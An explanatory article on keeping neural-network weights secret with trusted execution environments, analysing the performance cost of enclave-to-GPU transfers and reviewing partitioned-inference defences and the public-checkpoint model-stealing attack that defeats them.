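# Protecting neural network weights with trusted execution environments: the cost of communicating with the accelerator

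## Why model weights and fast chips end up on opposite sides of a trust boundary

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates so that neither the operating system nor the machine's owner should be able to read or alter what happens inside. Companies use TEEs to run software on machines they do not control. Trained neural networks are good candidates for this protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that training and fine-tuning a large one can cost tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the resulting file has the product. But neural networks run at useful speed only on accelerators, chips built for matrix arithmetic, of which the graphics processor (GPU) is the most common, and most accelerators lie outside the enclave. The model's owner can therefore run it slowly inside the enclave,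 or let data and commands pass between the enclave and an accelerator. Each transfer, called a crossing, takes time and may reveal useful information to the machine's owner.

### What the accelerator computes

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, are set during training. Most of the weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input matrix X by a weight matrix W to give Y = XW. X has one row for each item in the input, which in a language model is a token (a word or a piece of a word). If X has n rows of d numbers and W has d rows and m columns, the layer needs n × d × m multiplications.

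Neural networks apply non-linear operations between their linear layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero; softmax turns a row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one; normalisation layers rescale each row. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of enclaves on users' own devices, reports that these operations make up less than 5% of a network's computation. For a linear layer, (A + B)W = AW + BW, so a computer can add something to the input and subtract its effect from the output afterwards. This property is important for security, and non-linear operations such as softmax and ReLU don't have it.

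Language models stack dozens of blocks with the same structure, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The block multiplies its input X by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes Softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. In the Llama family of models, the feed-forward module computes (SiLU(XW_gate) ⊙ XW_up)W_down, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Nearly all the computation in both formulas is matrix multiplication, but each has a non-linear step between multiplications. A system that runs the non-linear steps in one place and the multiplications in another therefore has to move data several times per block.

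A language model generates text in two phases, as *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so X has one row per prompt token. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens at each step, it stores them in a KV cache. Each decode step computes a query, a key and a value for only the newest token, appends the key and value to the cache, and applies the query to the whole cache to compute attention. X now has only one row, so the matrix-by-matrix multiplication becomes vector-by-matrix.

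During prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the chip can use each weight a thousand times after fetching it from memory, so speed depends mostly on how fast the chip multiplies. During decode for a single user, it has to fetch each weight again for every token, so speed depends mostly on how fast memory delivers the weights. A 500-token answer also takes about 500 passes through every layer, and any fixed delay per layer recurs on each pass.

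GPUs suit both phases because they have thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel and memory that supplies data many times faster than a CPU's. A CPU has a few dozen general-purpose cores. Recent Intel server CPUs also include matrix units, but GPUs remain much faster for large models. When Chrapek and colleagues ran the 70-billion-weight version of Llama2 inside a TEE spread over two server CPUs, it missed their target of 200 milliseconds per token, roughly human reading speed. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that a single machine with GPUs takes tens of milliseconds for a model of that class. Li and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times on consumer hardware for a model that runs wholly inside the enclave.

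### What a TEE promises

The hardware provides three guarantees. Confidentiality means that software outside the enclave, including the operating system kernel, cannot read its memory. Integrity means that outside software cannot change the enclave's code or data unnoticed. Attestation means that the hardware signs a statement of what software and configuration the TEE is running, which lets a distant company trust a machine it has never seen.

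Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by an AI security firm and an AI developer, describes how a model owner can use attestation to release weights:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores them anywhere convenient. The decryption key stays on a key server.
2. The machine starts the enclave, and the hardware computes hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the program.
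3. The enclave generates a fresh key pair and sends the key server an attestation document with the hashes and the public key, signed by the hardware.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key under the enclave's public key and sends it over.

Only the enclave can open that message, so the weights are readable only inside it. The enclave's program normally contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect it. They should do so because a program that is allowed to decrypt the weights could also leak them.

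TEE families differ in what they isolate. Intel's SGX protects part of a single process, called an enclave. Users have to trust little software, but the program must leave the enclave whenever it needs something from the operating system, such as a file, and early users had to divide their code by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Existing software runs there with little change, but users must trust the whole operating system inside it. Phones usually use Arm's TrustZone, which sets up a separate system beside the normal one. Researchers have attacked the hardware of several of these designs, but most work on protecting models assumes the TEE itself is secure.

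None of these CPU features automatically covers a GPU connected over a bus. Pattern Labs and Anthropic single out two problems with that physical separation. Weights, inputs and architectural details have to travel between the chips, and the accelerator's own debugging and measurement functions, such as memory dumps and performance counters, could expose the data that the CPU protects.

### Who the attacker is

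Two settings recur in the literature, and they differ in what the attacker owns.

In the device setting, a company ships its model to a customer. The customer's phone, desktop or office server has a CPU with a TEE, but its GPU or similar chip has none. This is normal for consumer hardware. Li and colleagues give NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX A6000 as examples of cards with no confidential mode. In June 2024, an H100, which has a confidential mode, cost about $30,000, while a 4090 cost less than $2,000.

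The suspected thief here is the customer, and without a TEE the theft is easy. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes attackers who extract the model file from an app, where recognisable file formats help them, or dump the device's memory while the model runs. Encrypting the stored file protects against the first attack but not the second, because ordinary inference needs the weights unencrypted in memory.

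With a TEE in place, the customer still controls everything around it. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the attacker runs the operating system, can read any weights on the GPU and sees the data that crosses to and from the enclave. The attacker can also change the GPU's results before they return to the enclave, then watch how it reacts. To be realistic, the threat model also assumes that the attacker can work out the model's architecture and download public datasets and public checkpoints, the free pretrained models that many private models are derived from. The customer's own inputs need no protection, since the customer already knows them. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the TEE and side channels, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

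In the hosted setting, a cloud operator runs the model in a data centre. The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguishes three parties, none of whom wants to have to trust the others: the model owner, the users who send data, and the service provider that runs the machines. It assumes that an attacker, through a break-in or a corrupt employee, has full control of everything outside the TEE, including the host machines, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. User prompts need as much protection as the weights. The guide also cites a RAND report on securing model weights, which strongly recommends confidential computing for models dangerous enough to need defending against state-sponsored theft.

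The hosted setting is easier because GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) brings the GPU inside the confidential VM's protected zone. NVIDIA's own page, *What Is Confidential Computing?*, lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations as supporting it. The company also markets the mode for models that run on a customer's own premises, so the difference between the two settings is the hardware, and a customer can move to the easier one by buying a server that supports GPU-CC. For operators, the debate is now largely about money. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) frames the practical question as how much performance capacity they must set aside when they turn the mode on.

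### What counts as stealing a model

Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a copy that behaves like the model, without permission. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights directly. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers to queries and has to train an imitation, called a surrogate, on those answers.

Stealing a model takes much less effort when the attacker can read its weights. Li and colleagues describe this white-box theft as accurate and needing almost no queries, whereas a black-box attacker usually needs tens of thousands of queries and gets a worse copy. In their experiments, which allowed few queries, copies stolen from a fully exposed model were 4.57 times as accurate as copies stolen from a model wholly inside the TEE. An attacker who made more queries would presumably narrow that gap. Access to the weights also makes it easier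 to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters if the model was trained on sensitive data such as medical files.

So the usual security goal is only to reduce a white-box attacker to a black-box one. Li and colleagues treat a model that sits entirely in the TEE and returns only a predicted label as the upper bound on protection, and they judge schemes with less overhead by how close they come to it. Even at that bound, the TEE doesn't stop an attacker from collecting answers and training on them. The bound is lower still for a language model, because its answers carry far more information than a single label.

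### Why not do it all with cryptography

Two cryptographic methods avoid the need to trust special hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation splits the data into random-looking shares and gives them to several machines, which exchange messages to compute the result together. Multiplying by the weights normally takes most of a neural network's running time, but under both methods it is comparatively manageable. Softmax and similar functions, which are trivial on a GPU, take most of the time instead, because designers have to replace them with polynomials or with many rounds of messages.

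The bill is enormous. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 such systems for Transformers and found that the largest conventionally protected model has stood at 13 billion weights since 2024. Extrapolating to 70 billion, they project between two minutes and several hours per token, three to five orders of magnitude above unprotected inference. The two-minute figure leaves out about 1.4 terabytes of key material that the machines need beforehand. These are projections from papers with very different assumptions, but measurements on smaller models give little reason to doubt the scale:

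| System | What it ran | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Themis (homomorphic) | Llama-3-8B, 128-token input, one H100 | 366 seconds |
| Cachemir (homomorphic) | Llama-3-8B, one output token, GPU | just under 100 seconds |
| FuseFSS (two servers) | GPT-2, 128-token input | 1.1 seconds and 0.8 GB of traffic |

The Themis figure comes from *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the FuseFSS figure comes from *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026). GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, yet each pass uses up about 12 GB of single-use keys. By comparison, Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses below 10% for CPU TEEs in most of their tests. They also note that homomorphic encryption does not protect integrity.

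Much of this work also doesn't try to hide the weights from the machine that runs the model. Fan and colleagues protect the user's prompt but treat the weights as public, and Ma and colleagues do too, unless they state otherwise. Das and colleagues count 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model, but they define model privacy as hiding the server's weights from the client. In Yu and colleagues' design, for example, the server holds the proprietary model in plaintext. Hiding weights from the client helps a company that runs its own servers. A company whose model sits on somebody else's machine would have to hide the weights from the computer doing the multiplying, and multiplication takes more computation when the weights are secret as well as the input.

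### Four ways to use the chip outside

The remaining option is a TEE, but it does not cover the fast chip. One response is partitioned inference, which splits the model so that the enclave keeps the layers or weights that seem most sensitive and the GPU runs the rest unprotected. Another is to mask the data. The enclave adds secret random noise R to X, the GPU computes (X + R)W, and the enclave subtracts RW, which it or the model owner has computed in advance. This hides X from the GPU but leaves W exposed. To hide W as well, the enclave's designers can use weight obfuscation, which disguises the weights, for instance by shuffling the matrix with a secret key and unshuffling the result.

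All of these work with an ordinary GPU, so they suit the customer's device. Masking and disguising rely on linearity, so the data typically returns to the enclave for each non-linear step, which adds many crossings between the enclave and the GPU. The remaining option is to bring the accelerator inside the protected zone. This requires a chip with hardware support for it, and designs that encrypt the link must encrypt all data passing between the CPU and GPU on one side and decrypt it on the other.

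## What each exchange between enclave and accelerator costs

Running the whole model in a CPU enclave avoids exchanges with the GPU, but inference is slower because isolation slows the CPU down and because even an unisolated CPU is slower than a GPU. Papers on partitioned inference often report both effects as a single slowdown. Recent server hardware has made the slowdown from isolation small, but the gap between CPU and GPU remains.

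### The whole model in a CPU enclave

For a long time most models simply didn't fit. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, list how much protected memory each kind of TEE offers:

| TEE | Protected memory |
|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | 16 to 64 MB |
| Intel SGX, first version | about 128 MB |
| Intel SGX, second version | about 128 MB on client machines, gigabytes on servers |
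| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | many gigabytes |

Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 16 GB, more than a hundred times the size of an early SGX enclave. The last matrix in the feed-forward module of a single block, one of 32, takes up 112 MB. When an SGX program outgrows its protected memory, the processor moves pages out to ordinary memory and back, encrypting and checking them each time, which slows the program down badly.

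The slowdown of up to 50 times that Li and colleagues cite dates from that period and comes from Slalom, an early system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh that split work between SGX and a GPU. Li and colleagues' own test, on an older desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 and a GeForce GTX 1080, separates the slowdown caused by the enclave from that caused by not using the GPU. Five image classifiers ran 7 to 12 times faster on the same CPU outside the enclave than inside it, and roughly 30 to 75 times faster on the GPU. Moving from the plain CPU to the GPU gained only a factor of two to nine, so for most of the models the enclave caused the larger slowdown. Besides encryption, the enclave was held back by having only about 93 MB of usable memory and by using fewer of the processor's cores than the unprotected program could.

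On servers, the overhead of isolation has since fallen to roughly 5 to 11%. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 models with 1,024-token prompts on a 32-core Intel server processor. SGX, with the large enclaves that servers allow, added about 5 to 6% overhead, and TDX added 5.5 to 11%. Part of TDX's overhead comes from virtualisation, since an unprotected virtual machine was already 2 to 5% slower than the bare machine. Much of the rest comes from encrypting memory. TDX added the most time in self-attention and in the SiLU multiplication, which move a lot of data. Its effect on throughput shrank as the processor handled more requests at once.

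When a model spanned two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%, because the link between the processors encrypts everything that passes over it and because TDX's driver ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX presents both processors' memory to the program as a single memory, so data can end up far from the core that needs it, and its overhead rose to as much as 230%.

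There is less direct evidence on the overhead of AMD's SEV-SNP for language models. Chrapek and colleagues cite benchmarks in which its overheads were close to TDX's. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports an overhead below 3% for an in-memory database, but this is only a rough guide to language models.

None of this restores the GPU's speed. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's H20, a data-centre GPU, with a modern server CPU. The H20 reads memory at up to 4 TB/s and performs over 145 trillion operations a second, while the CPU reaches up to 500 GB/s and about 1.2 trillion operations a second. The H20 thus has 8 times the bandwidth and about 120 times the arithmetic speed, so a CPU should fall much further behind in prefill than in decode. Matrix units in CPUs, such as Intel's, narrow the arithmetic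 gap.

Measured speeds for generating text are closer to the smaller ratio. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports 57 milliseconds per token on a GPU, 448 on a CPU and 554 inside an SGX enclave. Moving from the GPU to the CPU made the model nearly 8 times slower, and isolation added another 24%. These numbers need some caution because the model was a Llama2 cut down to four layers and the enclave may have been simulated. Intel had dropped SGX from its desktop chips some generations before the one in the test machine.

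*Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) reports a similar ratio, with small models running about 9 times faster on a GPU than in TDX. In the same tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights ran more than twice as fast in TDX as on the unprotected CPU. Encryption can't speed up a program, so the two CPU set-ups must have differed in some other way, and the comparison doesn't isolate the overhead of TDX.

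A CPU can be cheaper than a GPU for small jobs, even though it is slower. Using Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that Llama2-7B cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a CPU with TDX when few requests ran at once. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests, and at fewer with longer prompts. A company that serves a small model to a few users from rented servers may therefore not need a GPU, but running the model only on the CPU isn't an option on a customer's desktop with 128 MB of enclave memory.

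### What makes up the cost of a crossing

When the model does use a GPU outside the enclave, the GPU's own computing time is only part of the total. The split adds:

time = (crossings × fixed cost) + (bytes ÷ bandwidth) + work inside the TEE

Nayan and colleagues write inference time as a similar sum but put all the transfer time into one term. Separating the fixed overhead of each transfer from the time per byte is useful because a faster link reduces only the time per byte, while merging several small transfers reduces only the total fixed overhead.

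Every transfer takes a fixed minimum time, however little data it carries. The program asks the GPU's driver to copy the data, the driver prepares the copy and puts a command in the GPU's queue, the GPU's copy engine moves the data, and the GPU signals that it has finished. An SGX program has to leave the enclave to reach the driver, so the processor must save the enclave's state and invalidate its caches. A confidential VM can run the driver inside its own protected zone, but a GPU outside that zone can't read the VM's private memory, so the VM must first copy the data to memory it shares with the GPU.

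Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured transfer times on a server with an NVIDIA B300 GPU. With the GPU's confidential mode off, copying 32 bytes took 17 microseconds (µs), although the link at full speed could carry them in less than a nanosecond. Most small copies in PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks, took 25 to 32 µs. Confidential mode makes transfers slower, and some calls need around 330 µs of set-up.

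Bandwidth matters when transfers are large. On the same server, the link carried about 55 GB/s from the CPU's memory to the GPU. That speed depends on pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can fetch data directly. In Chen and colleagues' test, which used a TDX virtual machine and an unprotected GPU, the shared memory could not be pinned and the link delivered only about 15 GB/s. The extra copy from private to shared memory ran at up to 32 GB/s on one processor thread.

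The enclave computes the non-linear steps and does any masking or encryption of the data that leaves. Masking can take the largest share of the time. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds per layer of Llama-3-8B when the enclave computes a fresh mask's effect from scratch. The enclave may also check the GPU's answers. To test whether a returned matrix C equals AB, it can pick a secret random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which avoids multiplying the two large matrices. Chen and colleagues use a version of this test that tolerates rounding errors. On a 6,000-token prompt, checking one of the attention products in Qwen3-14B took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds to recompute it in the TEE.

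The GPU is usually idle while the enclave works. In ordinary inference, the program queues many operations in advance and the GPU runs them one after another, but in a split model the next multiplication needs a result that the enclave hasn't yet produced. The enclave then waits for the GPU. Chen and colleagues timed a split of this kind and found substantial idle time on both sides.

In Li and colleagues' split system for image classifiers, measured on their desktop, transfers took 35.6% of the time, work inside the enclave 61.5% and computation on the GPU only 2.8%. Running the unprotected part on the GPU instead of on the CPU outside the enclave made the system only about 30% faster, although whole models ran over six times faster on the GPU than on the CPU. Li and colleagues blame the transfers over the bus, but the work inside the enclave matters at least as much, because eliminating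 transfer time would have made the GPU version only about 55% faster. *Amulet* (2025), which avoids returning to the enclave between layers, also reports that earlier methods spent considerable time moving data in and out.

Cutting the work into pieces can reduce the waiting, because the enclave can process one piece while the GPU computes another. However, each extra piece adds fixed overhead. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of pieces, short prompts ran fastest with few pieces, while long prompts benefited from more. A single user's decode step has little work to divide, since each layer has to wait for the one before it.

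### A worked example: Llama-3-8B

The calculation below is an illustration based on the model's published dimensions, not a measurement. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks. Its token vectors are 4,096 numbers wide, and the feed-forward module widens them to 14,336. Keys and values have only 1,024 numbers each because groups of attention heads share them. Suppose the GPU computes every linear layer in the blocks and the TEE does everything else, including attention between tokens. Each block then needs four round trips, and for every token these numbers cross:

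| Multiplication on the GPU | Numbers sent to the GPU | Numbers sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward, gate and up | 4,096 | 28,672 |
| Feed-forward, down | 14,336 | 4,096 |

For each token, the enclave and accelerator exchange a total of 69,632 numbers per block. At two bytes per number, that is about 4.5 MB over 32 blocks, in 256 crossings. These figures exclude the model's final output layer and the commands that start each multiplication.

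For the next table, we assume 20 µs per crossing and 55 GB/s, close to what Yin and Wang measured for an ordinary GPU link. Its last row gives the least time an H20 running at its rated speeds would need for the model itself, reading 16 GB of weights for decode and doing about 16 trillion operations for prefill.

| | One decoded token | 1,000-token prompt in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 256 crossings | 5 ms | 5 ms |
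| Moving the bytes | 0.08 ms | 81 ms |
| GPU's own work, at best | 4 ms | 110 ms |

The number of crossings therefore limits decode, and the volume of data limits prefill. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the decoding of each token by 0.04 milliseconds. Halving the number of crossings would shorten it by 2.5 milliseconds but would hardly change the time to process the prompt. Crossings and data transfer take equal time at about 63 tokens per pass. A server that decodes for 63 users together would also reach that point, with the fixed crossing time spread across their tokens.

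These assumptions favour the split. At the speeds that Chen and colleagues measured in TDX, moving the prompt's data would take about 300 milliseconds on the link and another 140 for the copies between private and shared memory, unless the two overlapped. For decode, the fixed time per crossing determines whether the GPU is worth using. A server CPU that reads 500 GB/s needs at least 32 milliseconds to read the weights once, compared with 4 for the H20. Spread over 256 crossings, the 28-millisecond difference is about 110 µs each. If a crossing takes longer than that, the split is slower than running the whole model in the enclave, even before counting any work inside the TEE. A desktop CPU has less memory bandwidth, so there the split could still be faster with slower crossings.

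Real crossings can come close to that limit. Nayan and colleagues report 200 to 300 µs for each block of data that returns from the GPU. At 128 returns per token, the returns alone would take 26 to 38 ms. Transfers to the GPU took less than 10 µs, which suggests that the larger figure includes time spent waiting for the GPU to finish. A designer who wants to shorten the returns would need to know how much of that time is waiting, because a faster copy wouldn't reduce the wait.

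### Long prompts and long answers

The example computes attention between tokens in the TEE, which would be slow for long prompts. Sending those multiplications to the GPU would add traffic, because the enclave has to compute softmax between them. The GPU has to return a score for every pair of tokens, and the enclave has to send the softmax results back. With 32 attention heads and two bytes per number, transferring the full score matrices for a 1,000-token prompt adds about 4 GB of traffic, nearly as much as all the linear layers. At 6,000 tokens it adds about 147 GB, while the traffic for the linear layers grows only to 27 GB. At 55 GB/s, transferring the scores alone would take 2.7 seconds.

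Chen and colleagues tested this kind of split on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For attention alone, at 6,000 tokens, the split was slower than doing all the work in the TEE. They then moved softmax's exponentials to the GPU, had the TEE check the results, and overlapped the transfers with computation. With these changes, the complete models produced their first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than under the ordinary split. Part of that gain came from giving the TEE less to compute rather than from better communication. The scheme protects only the correctness of the answer and leaves the weights readable on the GPU.

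Long answers are slow to generate when the KV cache doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. In Llama-3-8B each token adds about 131 KB to the cache, so a 10,000-token context holds 1.3 GB. Sending that to the GPU for every new token would take 24 milliseconds at 55 GB/s, or 87 at the 15 GB/s that Chen and colleagues measured. In their tests with 10,000-token answers, the ordinary split was slower than running the whole model in the TEE. They had limited the GPU's cache to 2,000 tokens on a card with 96 GB of memory, so the result applies to a GPU with little memory to spare, for instance because many users share it. In a separate test that started with the entire cache in the TEE, the fastest arrangement usually sent 40 to 60% of it to the GPU and had the CPU process the rest in place. This was up to 1.7 times faster than sending everything.

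### Sending the weights instead

A designer could also keep the weights in the enclave and send them to the GPU whenever it needs them. At 55 GB/s, sending 16 GB of weights takes about 290 milliseconds, and decoding for a single user would repeat that transfer for every token. Each transfer takes more than 50 times as long as the 256 crossings, and about nine times as long as the server CPU needs to read the weights from its own memory. With long prompts, one copy of the weights serves the whole batch, so above roughly 3,600 tokens, sending the weights moves fewer bytes than sending the inputs and outputs of the linear layers. But an unprotected GPU would expose the weights as soon as they arrived, and they would have to be sent again for each token of the answer. For fast decoding, the weights have to stay in the GPU's memory, where the machine's owner can read them unless something disguises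 or protects them.

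## Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Partitioned inference works only if the part kept in the enclave is small enough to run quickly there, yet so important that the rest is of little use without it. Conventional software often splits well this way, since a program can keep its cryptographic keys in an enclave and run everything else outside. From about 2018, researchers looked for a similarly small and essential part of a neural network. They proposed five main candidates, and by 2024 an attack that started from freely available models had defeated a leading example of each.

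### Which part to hide

Li and colleagues sorted the published systems into five groups by which part of the model each one kept in the enclave, and chose one from each group to test.

DarkneTZ (2020) kept the deep layers, which are closest to the output, in the enclave because its designers had found that these layers reveal the most about which records were in the training data. In the test, the enclave held only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. Serdab (2020) kept the shallow layers, which are closest to the input, in the enclave to protect a user's images on an untrusted server. After several layers, the data no longer resembles the image. In the test, the enclave held the first four layers.

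SOTER, from 2022, kept a random fifth of the layers in the enclave and multiplied the weights of the others by a secret number before giving them to the GPU. Magnitude, from the same year, kept the largest 1% of each layer's weights by default, because adding noise to a few such weights ruins a model's accuracy. ShadowNet, from 2023, kept the non-linear layers and gave the GPU disguised versions of the linear ones. Non-linear layers such as ReLU contain no trained weights, so only the disguise protected the model.

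The choice of which part to keep in the enclave also determines how much data passes between the enclave and the GPU. *Amulet* reports that DarkneTZ and Serdab need a fixed number of exchanges with the enclave per inference, while for SOTER and ShadowNet the number grows with the number of layers in the enclave. Magnitude's traffic resembles ShadowNet's, because the GPU and the enclave each compute part of every layer and the enclave must add the parts together before applying ReLU.

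The table below is calculated from the published dimensions of ResNet18, a common image classifier with 18 layers of weights. The figures are for a 224 × 224 colour image, assuming four bytes per number.

| Part in the enclave | Exchanges per image | Data crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | one transfer in, then the answer | 2 KB |
| First five convolutions (close to Serdab) | one transfer in, one out | 1.4 MB |
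| Random fifth of the layers (SOTER) | 3 or 4 round trips | about 3.5 MB on average |
| Largest weights, or all non-linear layers (Magnitude, ShadowNet) | about 18 round trips | 17 MB |

At the server speeds assumed earlier (20 µs per crossing and 55 GB/s), the last layout would add about one millisecond per image. DarkneTZ sends thousands of times less data, and the GPU can run without interruption until the final layer.

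### Letting nothing back out

Data that leaves the enclave can reveal the weights inside. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, a single linear layer in the enclave whose inputs and outputs the attacker can see. The attacker collects input-output pairs and solves a system of linear equations for the weights. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 independent pairs are enough. If the enclave holds several layers in a row, the attacker can instead train a substitute for them on the pairs. Systems that move data in and out of the enclave many times therefore usually mask it, which takes extra time and preparation.

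Two designs avoid the problem by sending nothing intermediate out of the enclave. In MirrorNet, from 2023, the GPU runs a network with low accuracy, and a companion network in the enclave receives its features layer by layer and corrects the result. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *TBNet*, object that this still exposes the original model's architecture, which may itself be valuable. Their own system, TBNet, also hides the architecture of the enclave's network:

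1. The owner starts with two networks of the same shape. The one outside the enclave is the trained model.
2. At each layer, the enclave adds the outside network's output to its own and feeds the sum to its next layer. The owner trains both networks together, so that the enclave's network takes over part of what the model has learned.
3. The owner removes the least useful 10% of channels from both networks, retrains them, and repeats this until accuracy drops too far.
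4. The owner restores the outside network to its state before the last round of removal. Its shape then no longer matches that of the network in the enclave.

On ResNet18, before any pruning, this layout would send about 9 MB into the enclave per image. The outside network never uses results from the enclave, so it could run ahead without waiting. Liu and colleagues did not take advantage of this, and they ran everything on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 3. The image classifier VGG18 took 1.96 seconds per image, compared with 2.40 seconds for the whole model in the enclave, and ResNet20 took 3.27 seconds instead of 3.74. These savings of 18% and 13% are small because the enclave still runs a fairly large network. The enclave's memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.45.

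An attacker who copied the half of VGG18 outside the enclave got 69.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while the protected model got 90.7%. With ResNet20, the copy did no better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues let an attacker retrain the stolen half of VGG18 on the full training set for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the copy reached 65.6%, against 68.4% for the protected model. Someone who has all the training data hardly needs to steal the model, so this result is weak evidence about a realistic theft. A more serious concern is that the outside network has learned from the private data, a weakness the systems in the next test shared.

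### An attacker with a public checkpoint

Designers had mostly tested their systems against attackers who did not use public models. Ziqi Zhang, Ding Li and colleagues dropped that assumption in a paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, which tested three models. Li and colleagues extended the test to five models in November of that year. Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker works out the architecture of the protected model and downloads a public checkpoint with the same or an equivalent one.
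2. The attacker copies every exposed weight from the protected model into the checkpoint. Where the enclave hides a weight, the public value stays.
3. The attacker sends the protected model a few queries, amounting to less than 1% of its training data, and records the predicted labels.
4. The attacker trains the assembled model on those answers.

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the limit allows fewer than 500 queries. The attacker first uses the checkpoint to undo ShadowNet's disguise of the weights.

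Li and colleagues also used the stolen copy for membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. They trained a classifier to do this from the copy's confidence scores. The next table gives averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each column is scaled so that 1.00 is the attacker's result when the whole model sits in the enclave and returns only a label. For membership inference, 1.00 corresponds to 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing, so 1.37 means that about 68% of guesses were right.

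| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.57 | 1.37 |
| ShadowNet | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| DarkneTZ | 4.27 | 1.28 |
| SOTER | 4.20 | 1.16 |
| Serdab | 4.10 | 1.32 |
| Magnitude | 3.85 | 1.25 |

None of the five protected the model nearly as well as a full enclave. When ResNet18 classified CIFAR-100, the unprotected model was 81.6% accurate. The attacker's copy reached 70.1% against DarkneTZ and 79.3% against SOTER, but only 15.4% when the whole model was in the enclave. The comparison is a little unfair to Serdab, which was designed to protect users' images, and to DarkneTZ, which was designed to prevent membership inference. But a company that used either one to protect its weights would have lost most of the weights' value.

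The obvious remedy is to put more of the model in the enclave. Li and colleagues increased the hidden share until the attacks did no better than against a full enclave, and measured what percentage of the model's arithmetic then ran inside:

| Part in the enclave | To stop stealing | To stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 83% | 21% |
| Shallow layers | 94% | 71% |
| Largest weights | 82% | 53% |
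| Random layers | 97% | 46% |

DarkneTZ was therefore largely right about membership inference, though more than the last layer had to be hidden. Preventing model stealing required putting nearly the whole model in the enclave, which defeats the purpose of splitting it. Results also varied widely around the averages. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, hiding deep layers worked with 39% of the arithmetic in the enclave on two datasets, but required 100% on the other two. An owner would have to run the attacks on their own model to find the right share.

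Li and colleagues trace the failure to the owner fine-tuning a public model on private data before deciding which layers to hide. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so whichever layers the owner hides, the exposed ones contain some private information. The attacker can use the public checkpoint as a good first guess at the hidden layers, and a few hundred of the model's answers can then be enough to correct it.

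### Training the private part separately

TEESlice, the system that Li and colleagues propose, reverses the order. The owner splits the model first and trains only the part that will stay secret:

1. The owner takes a public model as the backbone and leaves its weights unchanged. In the experiments on image classifiers, this was always ResNet18.
2. The owner adds small private layers, called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds into another layer at most two steps further on. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer that it accompanies.
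3. The owner trains the slices on the private data, along with a number for each slice that scales its output and so measures its importance. The training objective also penalises size.
4. The owner removes the least important slices and retrains the rest. This repeats as long as accuracy stays within 1% of what a conventionally trained model achieves.
5. On the customer's device, the GPU computes the backbone's linear layers. The enclave computes the slices and all non-linear operations, masks the features that it sends to the GPU, and checks the results that return.

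The GPU now holds only weights that anyone could download, so they contain no private information, provided that the masks hide the data in transit. With the earlier systems, an owner had to hope that the exposed weights revealed little.

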